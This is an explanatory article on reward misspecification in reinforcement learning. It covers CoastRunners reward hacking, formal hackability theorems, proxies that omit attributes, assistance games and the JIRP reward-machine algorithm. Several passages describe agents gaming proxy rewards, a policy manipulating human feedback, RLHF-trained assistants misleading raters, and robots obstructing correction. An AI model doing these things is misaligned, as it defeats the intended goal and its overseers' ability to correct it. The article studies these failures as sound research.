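# Fixing a reward in advance or learning it together with the policy: how rewards go wrong and when they can be corrected

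## Fixed rewards and rewards learned during training

Reinforcement learning is a branch of machine learning in which a program, called an agent, learns by trial and error which behaviour earns the most reward. The agent acts in an environment, such as a video game, a simulated robot's surroundings or a conversation with a user, and chooses each action using a rule called its policy. After an action, the agent receives a reward, which is a single number, and the training algorithm adjusts the policy to make better-rewarded behaviour more likely. Many tasks are divided into episodes, such as one race or one conversation, each with a start and an end.

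An agent is trained to increase its return, the sum of its rewards from a given moment onwards. Designers usually shrink later rewards by a discount factor. In an example from *Reinforcement Learning* (Murphy, 2024), the factor is 0.99 per step, so a reward of 1 is worth 0.86 if it is 15 steps away and 0.84 if it is 17 steps away. The agent therefore does slightly better on the shorter route.

None of this checks whether the reward is the right one. The intended reward is the function that would express what the designers or users want, even if no one can write it down. The agent trains on a stand-in, called the proxy reward. Designers can fix the proxy before training or keep revising it from evidence while the policy trains, and the two approaches fail in different ways.

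### The boat race

The standard example of a bad proxy comes from OpenAI's *Faulty reward functions in the wild* (2016), in which researchers trained an agent on CoastRunners, a boat-racing game. Most people would say the aim is to finish the course quickly and ahead of the other boats, but the game gives points for hitting targets along the route and does not directly reward progress round the course. The researchers assumed the score would reflect finishing, so they included the game in an internal benchmark.

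The trained boat found an isolated lagoon and circled there, knocking over the same three targets each time they reappeared. It caught fire, hit other boats and went the wrong way along the track. On average, it scored 20 percent higher than human players.

Circling earns more proxy reward than racing, so the learning algorithm had not failed, and a stronger one would presumably have circled more efficiently. This is called reward hacking, which means raising the proxy reward in ways that lower or do not raise the intended reward. The term also has a formal definition.

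DeepMind (2020) explains the CoastRunners case as one of reward shaping, which means rewarding an agent for steps toward a goal because it reaches the goal too rarely to learn from that alone. Shaping can change which policy is best, but it won't if designers give every situation a score, called its potential, and reward the agent only for the change in potential from one situation to the next. Without discounting, a boat that circles the lagoon back to its starting point then gets no net reward from shaping, whereas the targets in CoastRunners gave it more reward on every lap. But this kind of shaping only preserves the underlying reward, so it would have helped only if the boat had already been rewarded for finishing the race.

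### Three designs

The boat trained on a reward that people had written by hand and then held fixed. Such a reward may be a formula, a game score, a test program or a written list of criteria. It is convenient because the target doesn't change and anyone can read it. However, it is usually fixed only for one training run. *Pitfalls of learning a reward function online* (Armstrong, Leike and colleagues, 2020) describes the usual process. Designers start with a simple proxy, see the agent find unintended behaviour that scores well, add requirements to the proxy, and train again.

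A second design replaces the hand-written formula with a reward model, a learned function that predicts reward, and freezes the model before the policy trains on it. Metz, Geiszl and colleagues (2025) used this design to compare kinds of feedback in *Reward Learning from Multiple Feedback Types*. They simulated human feedback, generating 10,000 pieces of each kind from agents that had already mastered the task. They fitted a reward model to each set and then trained new policies on that model. In three of their ten environments, some kinds of feedback produced policies as good as the expert agents. In others, such as the simulated robots Swimmer and Ant, the policies did much worse than policies trained on the true reward, even though the simulated feedback contained no mistakes.

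A frozen reward model is trained only on the behaviour in its data. Training then pushes the policy towards whatever the model scores highly, which may be behaviour that the data never covered. Researchers therefore often track how far a policy has moved from its starting point, usually with the Kullback–Leibler (KL) divergence. This is the average, over outputs produced by the new policy, of the logarithm of how many times more probable the new policy makes each output than the old one did. It is zero when the two policies are identical. If a language model stops giving answers that together had a probability of one half, and doubles the probability of every other answer, the divergence is the natural logarithm of 2, or about 0.69. A large value means only that the policy has moved a long way, which may have made it better or worse.

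Under joint learning, the remaining design, the reward model keeps changing while the policy trains. Christiano, Leike and colleagues (2017), in *Deep Reinforcement Learning from Human Preferences*, built the best-known version, with three processes running side by side:

1. The policy acts in the environment, and a reinforcement learning algorithm adjusts it to earn more of the reward that the current model predicts.
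2. The system picks pairs of clips from the policy's behaviour, each one to two seconds long, and a person says which clip is better.
3. A fitting procedure updates the reward model on all the comparisons collected so far, and the policy trains on the new version.

A drawback of learning the reward during training is that it changes while the policy is optimizing it. Christiano and colleagues therefore chose learning algorithms that tolerate a changing reward. They also asked for comparisons throughout training, often at first and then less often, so that the reward model was decent early on and could still adapt when the policy reached new situations. When they instead gathered every comparison at the start, the reward model captured only part of the true reward and the results were poor. They attributed this to shifts in the situations a policy visits as it learns.

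Reinforcement learning from human feedback (RLHF) means fitting a reward model to human judgements and training a policy on it, whether the reward model is frozen first or learned jointly with the policy. Iterated RLHF, which collects new judgements and refits the model in separate rounds, lies between these two designs. Murphy describes a more ambitious form of joint learning, the assistance game, which he credits to Stuart Russell. In an assistance game, the agent treats the user's reward function as an unknown part of its environment and assigns a probability to each candidate function. If the agent is unsure whether the user would like something, asking can be more useful than acting.

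### Inferring a reward from data

People can tell a learner what they want in several ways. They can demonstrate good behaviour, and inferring a reward from demonstrations is called inverse reinforcement learning. They can compare two pieces of behaviour and say which is better. They can also correct something the agent did, for instance by pushing a robot arm onto a better path. The learner may also observe reward signals directly, such as a payout after each action or a rating from 1 to 10, and estimate the underlying reward function.

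*Reward-rational (implicit) choice* (Jeon, Milli and Dragan, 2020) showed that most of the human signals can be modeled as a choice from a set of options, where the probability of choosing an option rises exponentially with its reward. The kinds of feedback differ mainly in the set. For a comparison, it is the two clips on the screen. For a demonstration, it is everything the person could have demonstrated, which is never listed explicitly. Pressing the off switch is also a choice, because the person could have done nothing, so the robot can infer that stopping there was better than what it was about to do. *Multi-Modal, Multi-Environment Machine Teaching for Robust Reward Learning* (2026) applies the same model to demonstrations, comparisons, corrections and emergency stops.

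For comparisons the template reduces to a formula from 1952, the Bradley–Terry model. Write r(A) for the total reward of clip A and r(B) for that of clip B. The probability that a person prefers A is

P(A preferred to B) = exp(r(A)) / (exp(r(A)) + exp(r(B)))

If r(A) is 3 and r(B) is 2, the probability that the person prefers A is exp(3) / (exp(3) + exp(2)), or about 0.73. Rewards of 103 and 102 give the same probability, because only the difference matters. A difference of 0 gives 0.5, and a difference of 2 gives about 0.88. Some versions multiply every reward by a factor β, which represents how reliably the person picks the better option. At β = 0 the person chooses at random, and as β grows the person picks the better clip nearly every time.

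Learning uses the formula in reverse, starting from people's choices and finding rewards that make those choices likely. The penalty for each comparison is minus the logarithm of the probability that the model gave to the person's choice. If the model predicts that A's reward is 1 higher than B's, the penalty is about 0.31 if the person picks A and 1.31 if the person picks B. If people pick A in 73 out of 100 showings, the total penalty is lowest when the predicted difference is about 1.

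### Three errors called misspecification

Writers on this subject use "misspecified" for very different faults, and more data helps with only one of them.

The boat race is an example of a written reward that was wrong. The agent gathered plenty of experience, but all of it was about how to score. More laps could not have shown that raising the score was the wrong goal, because the algorithm measured success only by the score.

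A poor estimate is a milder problem. Murphy describes agents that choose between actions whose chances of giving a reward are unknown, and that update their beliefs after every try. Suppose an action gives a reward 70 percent of the time, and the agent starts by treating every reward rate as equally likely. After one reward in three tries, its estimate is 0.40, which is far too low. After 700 rewards in 1,000 tries, it is 0.70. More tries correct the estimate, but if the agent gives up on the action after the unlucky start, the estimate stays too low.

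The third fault is a wrong assumption in the inference itself, which more data won't correct. The Bradley–Terry formula implies that people almost never choose the worse clip when the difference in reward is large. Christiano and colleagues thought people make some mistakes however obvious the answer, so they added a 10 percent chance that the rater answers at random. Suppose they were right about raters and another team uses the plain formula. If the true rewards of two clips differ by 5, raters will pick the better one about 94 percent of the time. Under the plain formula, 94 percent corresponds to a difference of about 2.8, and a million further comparisons of the same two clips will only make the team more certain of that figure. A true difference of 1 is estimated at about 0.89, so the error shrinks large differences much more than small ones. A policy trained on these estimates will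 undervalue avoiding the worst outcomes relative to collecting small gains.

Skalse and Abate point out in *Partial Identifiability and Misspecification in Inverse Reinforcement Learning* (2024) that inferring preferences from behaviour requires a model of how the two are related, and that no simple model will capture the real relationship. Their companion paper, *Quantifying the Sensitivity of Inverse Reinforcement Learning to Misspecification* (2024), finds that very mild errors in that model can produce very large errors in the inferred reward. Jeon and colleagues note a related problem with feedback such as demonstrations. The learner has to guess which options the person was choosing from, and a bad guess can lead it to infer the wrong reward.

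The learner's hypothesis class, the set of reward functions it can represent, is also an assumption. The reward model that Christiano and colleagues used for Atari games took the last four observations as input. If success depends on something that happened a minute earlier and left no trace on the screen, no setting of that model's parameters gives the correct reward. One response is to use a reward machine, a finite-state machine that tracks earlier events.

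### Two kinds of correction

The learner revises its reward estimate by a procedure that somebody chose beforehand, refitting the reward model as new comparisons arrive. Refitting can correct a poor estimate, but it cannot take the learner outside its hypothesis class or change the assumed model of the rater.

A person can also change the specification from outside, by rewriting the score, adding a missing feature or replacing the rater model. In principle this can correct any of the errors above, but somebody has to notice that something is wrong. In CoastRunners the agent scored higher than human players, so a benchmark that recorded only scores would not have shown the problem, and someone had to watch the boat to see it.

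The line between correcting a learner from outside and giving it evidence to learn from depends partly on how designers build the learner. Pressing an off switch is an outside intervention, but in the framework of Jeon and colleagues it is also evidence about the right reward. They treat a hand-written reward as evidence too, since its author presumably chose it expecting it to lead to good behaviour. A learner built this way could in principle treat its own reward as uncertain, but to correct a mistake it would still need evidence that bears on the mistake and a hypothesis class that contains the right reward.

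It would also need evidence that the policy cannot distort. Armstrong and colleagues see an advantage in keeping a person in the loop, who can correct the reward as the agent finds exploits. But they warn that if the agent maximises its reward while still learning what that reward is, the policy can optimise the person's feedback too, manipulating the person to get a reward that is easier to earn.

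## Formal results on rewards fixed before training

A policy cannot influence a reward that was fixed before training, so the danger Armstrong and colleagues warned of does not arise. But a policy can still improve on the proxy reward while getting worse on the intended one, as in the boat race. Whether this can happen in a given case depends on how the two rewards differ and which policies the agent can reach.

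### Hackable pairs of rewards

Skalse, Howe and colleagues (2022), in *Defining and Characterizing Reward Hacking*, gave the first formal definition of reward hacking. They compare two reward functions by how they rank policies. Write J₁(π) for the expected return of policy π under the first reward and J₂(π) for its expected return under the second. The pair is hackable, relative to an environment and a set of policies, if the set contains two policies π and π′ with

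J₁(π) < J₁(π′) and J₂(π) > J₂(π′)

A proxy reward and an intended reward form a hackable pair if some switch of policy raises the proxy return and lowers the intended return. If no such switch exists, the pair is unhackable.

Their example is a robot that can clean an attic, a bedroom and a kitchen, for an owner who values each clean room at 1. A proxy that rewards only the attic is hackable, because cleaning the attic alone scores 1 and cleaning the other two rooms scores 0, although the owner prefers two clean rooms to one. A proxy that rewards only the attic and the bedroom is unhackable. The robot may leave the kitchen dirty, but no choice of rooms scores higher than another on this proxy while being worth less to the owner.

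Small differences in value can determine whether a pair of rewards is hackable. Suppose the attic, bedroom and kitchen are worth 1, 1.5 and 2 to the owner, and the proxy counts each as 1. This pair is unhackable. If the kitchen is worth 3 instead, the pair is hackable, because the attic and bedroom together score higher than the kitchen on the proxy (2 to 1) but are worth less to the owner (2.5 to 3).

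These examples assume that the robot either cleans a room or doesn't. If it can also choose at random whether to clean a room, even the proxy that ignores only the kitchen becomes hackable. Cleaning just the attic scores 1 on that proxy and is worth 1 to the owner. A policy that always cleans the kitchen, and cleans the attic 90% of the time, scores 0.9 on the proxy but is worth 1.9 to the owner.

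Skalse and colleagues proved that, in any environment with finitely many states and actions, two rewards are unhackable on the set of all stochastic policies (those that may choose actions at random) only if they rank all policies identically or one of them gives every policy the same return. A proxy that ranks policies as the intended reward does is just as good, but one that gives every policy the same return provides no basis for choosing between them.

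The proof relies on the fact that a return is a weighted sum of visit counts, with the rewards as weights. A visit count is the expected number of times the policy takes a given action in a given state, discounted for delay, so it depends on the policy. If two reward functions rank policies differently, some small change in the visit counts raises one return and lowers the other. An agent that can freely adjust its action probabilities can make that change. In the cleaning robot example, the change was giving up a tenth of an attic for a whole kitchen.

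The theorem also holds for some smaller sets of policies that training is likely to produce, such as those whose return is within some small margin of the best, or those that nearly always choose the same action in a given state. It applies to any set that leaves the agent room to vary its action probabilities slightly in every direction.

The result is different for finite sets of policies, such as the set of all deterministic policies (those that never randomise) in these environments. Skalse and colleagues showed that for any intended reward and nearly any finite set, there is at least one unhackable proxy that is not constant and does not reproduce the intended ranking. *Imperfect World Models are Exploitable* (2026) corrected the theorem by adding the condition that the policies' visit counts must not all lie on one line. The visit counts of two policies always do, so with only two policies,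 any two rewards that each rank one above the other either agree or form a hackable pair. The main result still holds under this condition, but the theorem guarantees only that an unhackable proxy exists, not that a particular designer's proxy is unhackable.

Narrowing the set of policies far enough can still give a useful guarantee. *Repairing Reward Functions with Feedback to Mitigate Reward Hacking* (2025) shows that the repaired proxy and the true reward are unhackable relative to just two policies, the best one under the repaired proxy and a reference policy. If training on the repaired proxy finds the best policy, that policy therefore cannot score higher than the reference on the proxy but lower on the true reward. The result does not cover the policies that training passes through before then.

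Hackability is a weak criticism of a proxy reward, because one badly ranked pair of policies is enough to make the proxy hackable, however unlikely the agent is to find that pair. The definition also includes harmless cases. Skalse and colleagues note that a dishwashing agent is very unlikely to learn to solve climate change during training, so it hardly matters that a policy that did so would score badly on a dishwashing proxy. They cite experiments with written proxies in which hacking occurred in five of nine settings. They advise using a learned reward to train a policy in a controlled setting, then validating the policy itself before deploying it.

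### A proxy that leaves something out

The theorem on hackable pairs shows that a bad switch of policy exists, but not that an optimiser will make it. *Consequences of Misaligned AI* (Zhuang and Hadfield-Menell, 2021) gives conditions under which an optimiser must make such a switch. In its model, a person cares about several attributes of the world and wants more of each, but limited resources prevent them all from growing forever. The person gives a robot a proxy that counts only some of the attributes, and the robot changes the world step by step to raise the proxy as far as possible.

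For example, suppose true utility is √a + √b, the proxy counts only a, and 10 units can be divided between a and b. At the start, a = b = 3 and four units are unused. The robot adds the unused units to a before it takes any from b.

| State (a, b) | True utility | How the robot gets there |
|---|---|---|
| (3, 3) | 3.46 | Starting point |
| (7, 3) | 4.38 | Puts the four spare units into a |
| (9, 1) | 4.00 | Moves two units from b to a |
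| (10, 0) | 3.16 | Moves the last unit from b to a |

The proxy rises all the way down the table. Utility also rises at first, because the robot can use the spare units without giving anything up, and it drops below its starting value only when b has fallen to about 0.1. Someone who checked the results at (7, 3) would find the robot doing well and might conclude that the proxy was fine.

In this example b can't go below zero, so the loss is limited. Zhuang and Hadfield-Menell prove that the loss has no limit under two conditions. First, for any level of utility, the achievable states at least that good must form a bounded region, so that any state far enough away is either unachievable or worse than that level. Second, at least one omitted attribute must be able to fall far enough. The robot then eventually pushes utility below any given level, whichever attributes the proxy leaves out and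 however the robot optimises. The first condition is also necessary for this general guarantee.

Diminishing returns are the usual reason the first condition holds. The paper defines an attribute's sensitivity as the extra utility from a little more of it, divided by the extra resources used. The condition holds if each sensitivity never rises as its attribute increases and eventually approaches zero, if utility and resource use are both sums of separate terms for each attribute, and if the resources needed for a further unit never become negligible. The omitted attribute then becomes so scarce that a little more of it would add a lot of utility, while the robot keeps putting resources into attributes where more adds almost none.

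The paper's example is a content recommendation system. Its designers care about advertising revenue, engagement quality, content diversity and community well-being, but their proxy counts only revenue and engagement, which are easier to measure. In the model, utility rises, levels off and then falls quickly. Every other pair of attributes also eventually leads to a net loss, so choosing a better pair only postpones the loss.

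### Revising the proxy in time

Zhuang and Hadfield-Menell then let the person intervene at regular intervals, either to give the robot a new proxy or to switch it off. These interventions alone do not guarantee a good outcome, because in the worst case the robot destroys a large amount of an omitted attribute for a tiny gain on the proxy, and the person's safest choice is to switch it off immediately.

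The result improves if the robot wastes nothing, so that whatever it takes from an omitted attribute goes into the ones the proxy includes. The person should then write a proxy from the attributes with the highest sensitivities, holding the others at their current values. Near the current state, anything that increases this proxy also increases true utility. The person can keep increasing true utility by replacing the proxy each time before the robot moves beyond the states where this holds.

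In the illustration, suppose the person stops the robot at (7, 3). Utility there rises at a rate of about 0.19 per unit of a and 0.29 per unit of b, so the new proxy should count b. The robot then moves units from a to b. After two units it reaches (5, 5), where utility is 4.47, the highest possible. But the new proxy is as incomplete as the old one, so the robot continues. After four units it is at (3, 7), and utility is back to 4.38, its value at (7, 3). If nobody intervenes, it ends at (0, 10), where utility is again 3.16. Switching the proxy therefore helps only if the person revises it again or stops the robot before it has moved four units. If the robot moves five units between reviews, it reaches (2, 8), where utility is 4.24, and the person would have done better to switch it off at (7, 3).

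The general result also requires that the robot not change the world too fast for the person to react. It assumes that the person can see the state of the world and knows which attributes matter most in that state, and that the robot does not obstruct the person's changes. The off-switch game models a robot's incentive to obstruct them. The person makes every correction using their own judgement, and the robot never learns what the omitted attributes are worth. Zhuang and Hadfield-Menell get a stronger result by adding another demanding assumption, that the robot can hold every omitted attribute constant. If each new proxy includes the most and the least sensitive attributes, the process converges to the best achievable state.

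### Low error and high regret

One advantage of a learned reward model over a handwritten formula is that designers can measure its error on examples held back from training. A low error is reassuring only if it leads to a good policy. The standard measure of a policy's quality is regret, the difference under the intended reward between the highest expected return any policy could earn and the expected return of the trained policy.

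*The Perils of Optimizing Learned Reward Functions* (Fluri et al., 2024) examines how a reward model can have low error on its training distribution while the policy trained on it has high regret. The error is an average over the data, so it can be low even when the reward model makes a large mistake about something rare, which the policy then learns to exploit.

Suppose a chatbot can give 1,000 answers to a question, and each makes up a thousandth of the data. The best answer is worth 0.9. The reward model scores 999 of the answers exactly right, but it scores the remaining answer at 1 when it is worth 0. The average error is only 0.001. A policy that maximises the model's score always gives the bad answer, so its regret is 0.9.

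A low enough average error would guarantee low regret. Let e be the average error and p the share of the data taken up by the rarest answer. The errors on the best answer and on the answer the policy picks add up to at most e/p, so regret is also at most e/p. If e and p are both 0.001, this limit is 1, which is too high to be useful. With the same p, guaranteeing a regret of at most 0.1 would require an average error of at most 0.0001. A language model can produce a vast number of answers, many with a probability below one in a billion, so the same guarantee would require an average error below one ten-billionth. If an answer is missing from the data, p is zero and no average error is low enough.

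Designers can instead keep the policy close to its starting point, which limits the damage without correcting the reward. If the policy starts by giving all 1,000 answers equally often, a policy that always gives the bad answer has a KL divergence of about 6.9 from that starting point. With a limit of 1, the policy can still give the bad answer about 22 percent of the time.

In longer tasks, an error in the reward for one state can determine everything the agent does. *Misalignment from Treating Means as Ends* (2025) constructs a case in which the proxy reward is correct except at a stepping stone on the way to the real goal. Reaching the goal earns a large reward M, but the agent must then spend a long time in an ordinary state. The proxy gives M/20 for each step spent at the stepping stone. If a trip to the goal and back takes 100 steps, it earns an average of M/100 per step, a fifth of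 what the agent gets by staying at the stepping stone. The best policy under the proxy therefore stays there forever.

An agent with the right reward can also go wrong by planning with faulty predictions of what its actions will lead to. *Imperfect World Models are Exploitable* shows that even accurate predictions can rank two policies in the wrong order, and it bounds the size of the misranking. If rewards lie between 0 and 1 and the predicted probabilities are off by at most δ, its simplified bound limits the misranking to 100δ at a discount factor of 0.9 and 10,000δ at 0.99. If the reward were off by at most δ at every step instead, the limits would be 10δ and 100δ, because reward errors only add up over time. A reward model that is slightly wrong everywhere is therefore much less worrying than one that is badly wrong about something rare, even though both can have the same average error.

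### Learning the reward and acting on it in one policy

A person who supplies all the data before training has to guess what the agent will need to know. *Learning to Interactively Learn and Assist* points out that people are least certain at this stage about what information would help. In an interview with the podcast TalkRL, Rohin Shah made the related point that reinforcement learning treats a handwritten reward as specifying the best behaviour in every situation that could arise, even though nobody has checked them all.

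In *Benefits of Assistance over Reward Learning* (2020), Shah and colleagues argue for combining reward learning and policy training. Designers can look for one policy that both learns what the person wants and acts on it. The formal setting is the assistance game. Dylan Hadfield-Menell explained on the AXRP podcast (2021) that its two players, the person and the AI system, share a goal that only the person knows at the start.

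The game has a set of states, a set of actions for each player, and a reward function with an unknown parameter θ that represents the person's goal. θ is drawn from a known distribution, and only the person sees it. The person and the assistant then act and receive the same reward, which depends on θ. The assistant's policy maps everything it has observed, including the person's actions, to its next action. The best policy earns the most reward on average over the possible values of θ.

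A policy in an assistance game can plan for what it will learn later about the reward. Christiano and colleagues' system updates its reward model during training, but its policy trains on the current model as if it were correct.

Suppose a robot has to paint a fence blue or green. The owner is equally likely to want either colour and is out for the first hour. Preparing the fence takes an hour and painting it takes another. The right colour is worth 10, the wrong one is worth 0, and each hour until the job is done reduces the total by 1. If the robot guesses the colour at the start, it can expect 5 − 2 = 3. If it waits to ask the owner before starting, it finishes after three hours and gets 10 − 3 = 7. If it prepares the fence while the owner is out and then asks, it gets 10 − 2 = 8, because the preparation is the same for both colours. If interrupting the owner reduced the total by 6, asking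 would give at most 2, so the robot would do better to guess.

*AssistanceZero* (Laidlaw, Bronstein and colleagues, 2025) argues that assistance games also address the incentive to deceive that RLHF can give an assistant, because they model the interaction with the user explicitly. A policy rewarded for high ratings can gain reward by misleading the rater. In an assistance game, the assistant is rewarded for serving the user's goal θ, and a rating is only evidence about that goal.

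### The case for keeping the reward fixed

Assistance games are much harder to solve than ordinary reinforcement learning problems because a plan has to account for what the person would do under every possible goal. With 10 possible goals and 5 actions available to the person, there are 5¹⁰ ways to match actions to goals, nearly 10 million for a single step. Malik, Palaniappan and colleagues (2018), in *An Efficient, Generalized Bellman Update for Cooperative Inverse Reinforcement Learning*, removed this exponential growth by using the fact that the person already knows the goal. Even so, according to *AssistanceZero*, the few earlier studies used about ten or fewer reward parameters, small grid worlds and unrealistic goals such as collecting lemons. Ananthakrishnan, Bedaywi and colleagues, in *Provably Optimal Learning Algorithms for Assistance Games* (2026), give the first provably efficient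 learning algorithms for a version in which the person and the assistant interact repeatedly. They measure regret against the best pair of policies the two could have followed in hindsight.

The problem gets even harder if the person is also learning, because the assistant then has to track what the person believes as well as what they want. *post mortem ing my earliest ml research paper 7 years later* reports that, in one such setting, simulating the human was easy but finding the best policy for the robot was not.

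An assistant also needs a model of how the person behaves, and a wrong model can make it useless or even harmful. *The Assistive Multi-Armed Bandit* (2019) simulated people who choose repeatedly among options while still learning which they like. An assistant with the correct model of how they learned improved results for all four kinds of imperfect learner tested. When it assumed that the person already knew the best option and only slipped occasionally, the outcome could be worse than with no assistant. *Zero-Shot Assistance in Sequential Decision Problems*, by De Peuter and Kaski, takes a more cautious approach. Its assistant accounts for the person's biases and only advises the person, who remains the main decision-maker.

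A fixed reward is stable and open to inspection. It lets designers compare two training runs on the same scale and sometimes test the reward against the intended one before training starts. Skalse and colleagues give a procedure that determines, for a finite set of policies, whether a reward has a useful simplification, meaning a proxy that treats some unequal policies as equal but never reverses their order or separates policies that were tied. Their software finds all such proxies for a given ranking of policies. But using it requires knowing the intended ranking, and their worked example has only two states, two actions and four policies.

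## An algorithm that learns a reward machine and a policy together

Designers who cannot write down the right reward may still be able to recognise success, for example with a test at the end of a task. A learner can then guess how the reward works, act on the guess, and compare the rewards it predicted with those it received. *Joint Inference of Reward Machines and Policies for Reinforcement Learning* (Xu, Gavran and colleagues, 2019) presents JIRP, an algorithm that does this and replaces its guess when an episode contradicts it. The paper proves that, under strict conditions, JIRP ends up with the best policy.

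### Reward machines

A robot that delivers coffee should earn a reward for entering the office only if it has already been to the coffee machine. A reward that depends only on the robot's current position can't express this, because the robot can be in the office with or without the coffee. A reward machine, which Toro Icarte and colleagues introduced in 2018, adds a memory of what the robot has already done.

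The designers first choose which events to track, such as reaching the coffee machine or reaching the office. At every step, a labelling function lists the events that have just happened. This list, which may be empty, is the step's label. A reward machine then has four parts:

- a finite set V of states
- a starting state v₀ in V
- a transition function δ, where δ(v, ℓ) is the next state if the machine is in state v and reads the label ℓ
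- an output function σ, where σ(v, ℓ) is the reward the machine gives at that step

The machine turns any sequence of labels into a sequence of rewards. Its current state records everything about the past that affects future rewards. An ordinary reinforcement learning algorithm can therefore learn the task if it uses both the machine's state and the environment's state.

Xu and colleagues use the example of a car driving from A to B through a residential area. The horizontal roads have priority, so the car must not stop on them. On the vertical roads, it must stop at each intersection for exactly one unit of time. After a fixed period, such as 100 units of time, the car receives a reward of 1 if it reached B without breaking a rule and 0 otherwise, so it can't determine from a reward of 0 where it went wrong.

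A reward machine for this task needs one state each for driving on a priority road, driving on an ordinary road, waiting at an intersection on an ordinary road, and having broken a rule. If the car is in the waiting state and waits a second time, the machine moves to the broken-rule state and never leaves it. If the car instead turns onto a priority road or drives straight on, the machine moves to the driving state for the road it is now on.

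### How JIRP revises its guess

JIRP knows the events but not the machine. It starts with an arbitrary machine as its hypothesis and repeats these steps:

1. The agent runs an episode. It keeps a separate table of values, called a q-function, for each state of the hypothesis machine, and uses the table for the current machine state to choose its actions. An entry in the table estimates the future reward from taking a particular action in a particular situation.
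2. JIRP runs the episode's labels through the hypothesis machine and compares the predicted rewards with the rewards that the environment gave.
3. If they differ anywhere, JIRP stores the episode as a counterexample. It never deletes one.
4. JIRP looks for the machine with the fewest states that reproduces the rewards in every stored episode. This becomes the new hypothesis.
5. The agent learns new q-functions for the new machine, or copies old ones where they still apply.

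During an episode, the agent updates the q-function of every machine state after each action. For the machine's current state, the agent uses the reward it received, and for the others it uses the reward the hypothesis predicts. A robot that walks to the office without coffee can therefore also learn how to get there with coffee.

The following example uses the task "coffee, then office". An episode ends when the robot enters the office, and the table leaves out steps where nothing happens. The first hypothesis is a machine that never gives a reward.

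| Episode | Events | Predicted rewards | Observed rewards | Smallest machine that fits afterwards |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | coffee, office | 0, 0 | 0, 1 | One state: the office gives 1 |
| 2 | office | 1 | 0 | Two states: the office gives 1 only after coffee |
| 3 | coffee, office | 0, 1 | 0, 1 | No change |

The robot succeeds by chance in the first episode. A one-state machine is enough to explain this, so the new hypothesis gives a reward for reaching the office, with or without coffee. The best policy under that hypothesis is to go straight to the office, where the robot receives no reward. A one-state machine always gives the same reward for the same event, so it can't fit both episodes, and JIRP has to add a second state.

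Several two-state machines fit the first two episodes, because neither episode contains two visits to the coffee machine. In one, a second coffee changes nothing, and in another it cancels the first. If JIRP picks the first machine, its after-coffee state makes the same predictions as the old one-state machine, so the agent can copy the old q-function and doesn't have to learn the way to the office again. If JIRP picks the second, its hypothesis is wrong, and only an episode with two coffees would show this, but the best policy is still to fetch one coffee and deliver it.

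### The convergence theorem

Xu and colleagues proved that JIRP converges to an optimal policy with probability 1 as the number of episodes goes to infinity. The proof assumes that some reward machine over the chosen events gives exactly the rewards of the environment. It also requires three things of the algorithm:

- JIRP must always infer a machine with the fewest possible states.
- The agent must keep exploring, so that every episode that could happen has some chance of happening.
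- Episodes must be able to last at least 2^(M+1) × (A+1) − 1 steps, where M is the number of states in the environment and A is the number of states in the true machine.

The true machine reproduces every stored episode, so the smallest machine that does so never has more than A states. Each new hypothesis differs from all the earlier ones, because each earlier one failed to reproduce some stored episode that the new one reproduces. There are only finitely many machines of that size that use the rewards in the task, so JIRP must eventually stop changing its hypothesis. If the last hypothesis were wrong about some sequence of labels that the environment can produce, it would also be wrong about one short enough to fit into an episode. Continued exploration would find that sequence with probability 1 and force another change, so the hypothesis would not be the last.

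This argument depends on requiring the smallest machine. Without that requirement, a learner could add new states for every surprising episode, memorising the past without ever settling on a rule.

The required episode length grows exponentially with the number of environment states. With 10 environment states and 4 machine states, it is 2¹¹ × 5 − 1 = 10,239 steps. The episodes in the tests by Xu and colleagues lasted between 100 and 1,000 steps. One of their environments is a grid of 9 by 12 cells, and with M = 108 the formula gives more than 10³³ steps even for a machine with a single state. The growth is exponential because a sequence of labels may not reveal where the agent is, so the proof requires tracking sets of possible positions. But the bound covers the worst case, and many mistakes show up much sooner, as in the coffee example, where one short walk to the office was enough to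 reveal the mistake.

The theorem also gives no upper limit on how many episodes JIRP needs. If the agent has four actions and acts at random 10 percent of the time, it takes any particular action it doesn't prefer with a probability of 2.5 percent. If only one particular sequence of ten such actions would reveal a mistake, the chance of seeing it in any one attempt is about one in 10¹⁶.

This makes some mistakes much easier to correct than others. If the hypothesis includes a reward that doesn't exist, the policy learns to pursue it, and the agent produces a counterexample by trying to collect it. But the policy doesn't learn to pursue a real reward that the hypothesis leaves out, so JIRP can correct that mistake only after the agent finds the reward through exploration.

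### The cost of finding the smallest machine

Deciding whether a machine with at most k states fits a set of episodes is NP-complete, which means that no known method solves every case in a time that grows only polynomially with its size. Xu and colleagues describe using a SAT solver, a program that searches for values that make a logical formula true, to check whether a machine with one state fits, then two, and so on. They found that this doesn't scale to large problems.

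They therefore used a faster method in their tests. It builds a tree with a separate state for every prefix of the stored episodes, then tries to merge pairs of states, keeping a merge if the machine still reproduces all the stored rewards. This takes polynomial time and always gives a machine that fits, but it may not be the smallest one, so the convergence guarantee no longer holds. Two other shortcuts preserve the guarantee. JIRP can collect counterexamples over a batch of episodes before it infers a new machine, and it can copy q-functions between equivalent states.

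### Results in three test domains

Xu and colleagues tested the methods on the driving task, four delivery tasks in a simulated office, and four crafting tasks in a grid based on the game Minecraft. One crafting task was to collect wood and take it to a workbench to make a stick. They ran each method ten times.

| Domain | Steps per episode | JIRP learned optimal policies within | Baselines |
|---|---|---|---|
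| Driving | 100 | 100,000 training steps | Almost no reward after up to 2 million steps |
| Office | 1,000 | 150,000 training steps | 60% of the optimal reward within 200,000 steps |
| Minecraft grid | 400 | 400,000 training steps | 50% of the optimal reward within 600,000 steps |

One of the two baselines was ordinary Q-learning with a yes-or-no record of which events had occurred. The other was a hierarchical method in which a high-level controller chose the next event to aim for and neural networks chose the individual moves.

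The yes-or-no record could not represent all of the tasks. In one office task, the agent has to visit the office, fetch coffee, return to the office and then go to the mail room. After fetching the coffee, it should head for the office if it hasn't yet returned there and for the mail room if it has. In both cases it has already visited the office and the coffee machine, so the record is the same and more training could not have fixed the problem. JIRP can add a state whenever it needs to remember something else, which probably explains part of its lead.

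In the driving test, JIRP learned a machine that differed from the one Xu and colleagues had drawn by hand, but both machines gave the same rewards for every sequence of labels that the car could produce.

### Why correction works here

JIRP can correct its hypothesized reward machine because the environment keeps giving the true reward, whatever the machine predicts. The policy affects which episodes JIRP sees, but it can't change the reward for a given sequence of events. If no machine of the current size fits the evidence, JIRP tries larger ones.

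However, JIRP corrects only its own description of the reward. In CoastRunners, given suitable events, it would have learned how the game awards points, but not that the designers wanted the boat to finish the race. Designers also have to choose the events. If they leave out the event of reaching the coffee machine, a reward machine can't require a visit to it, however many states it has.

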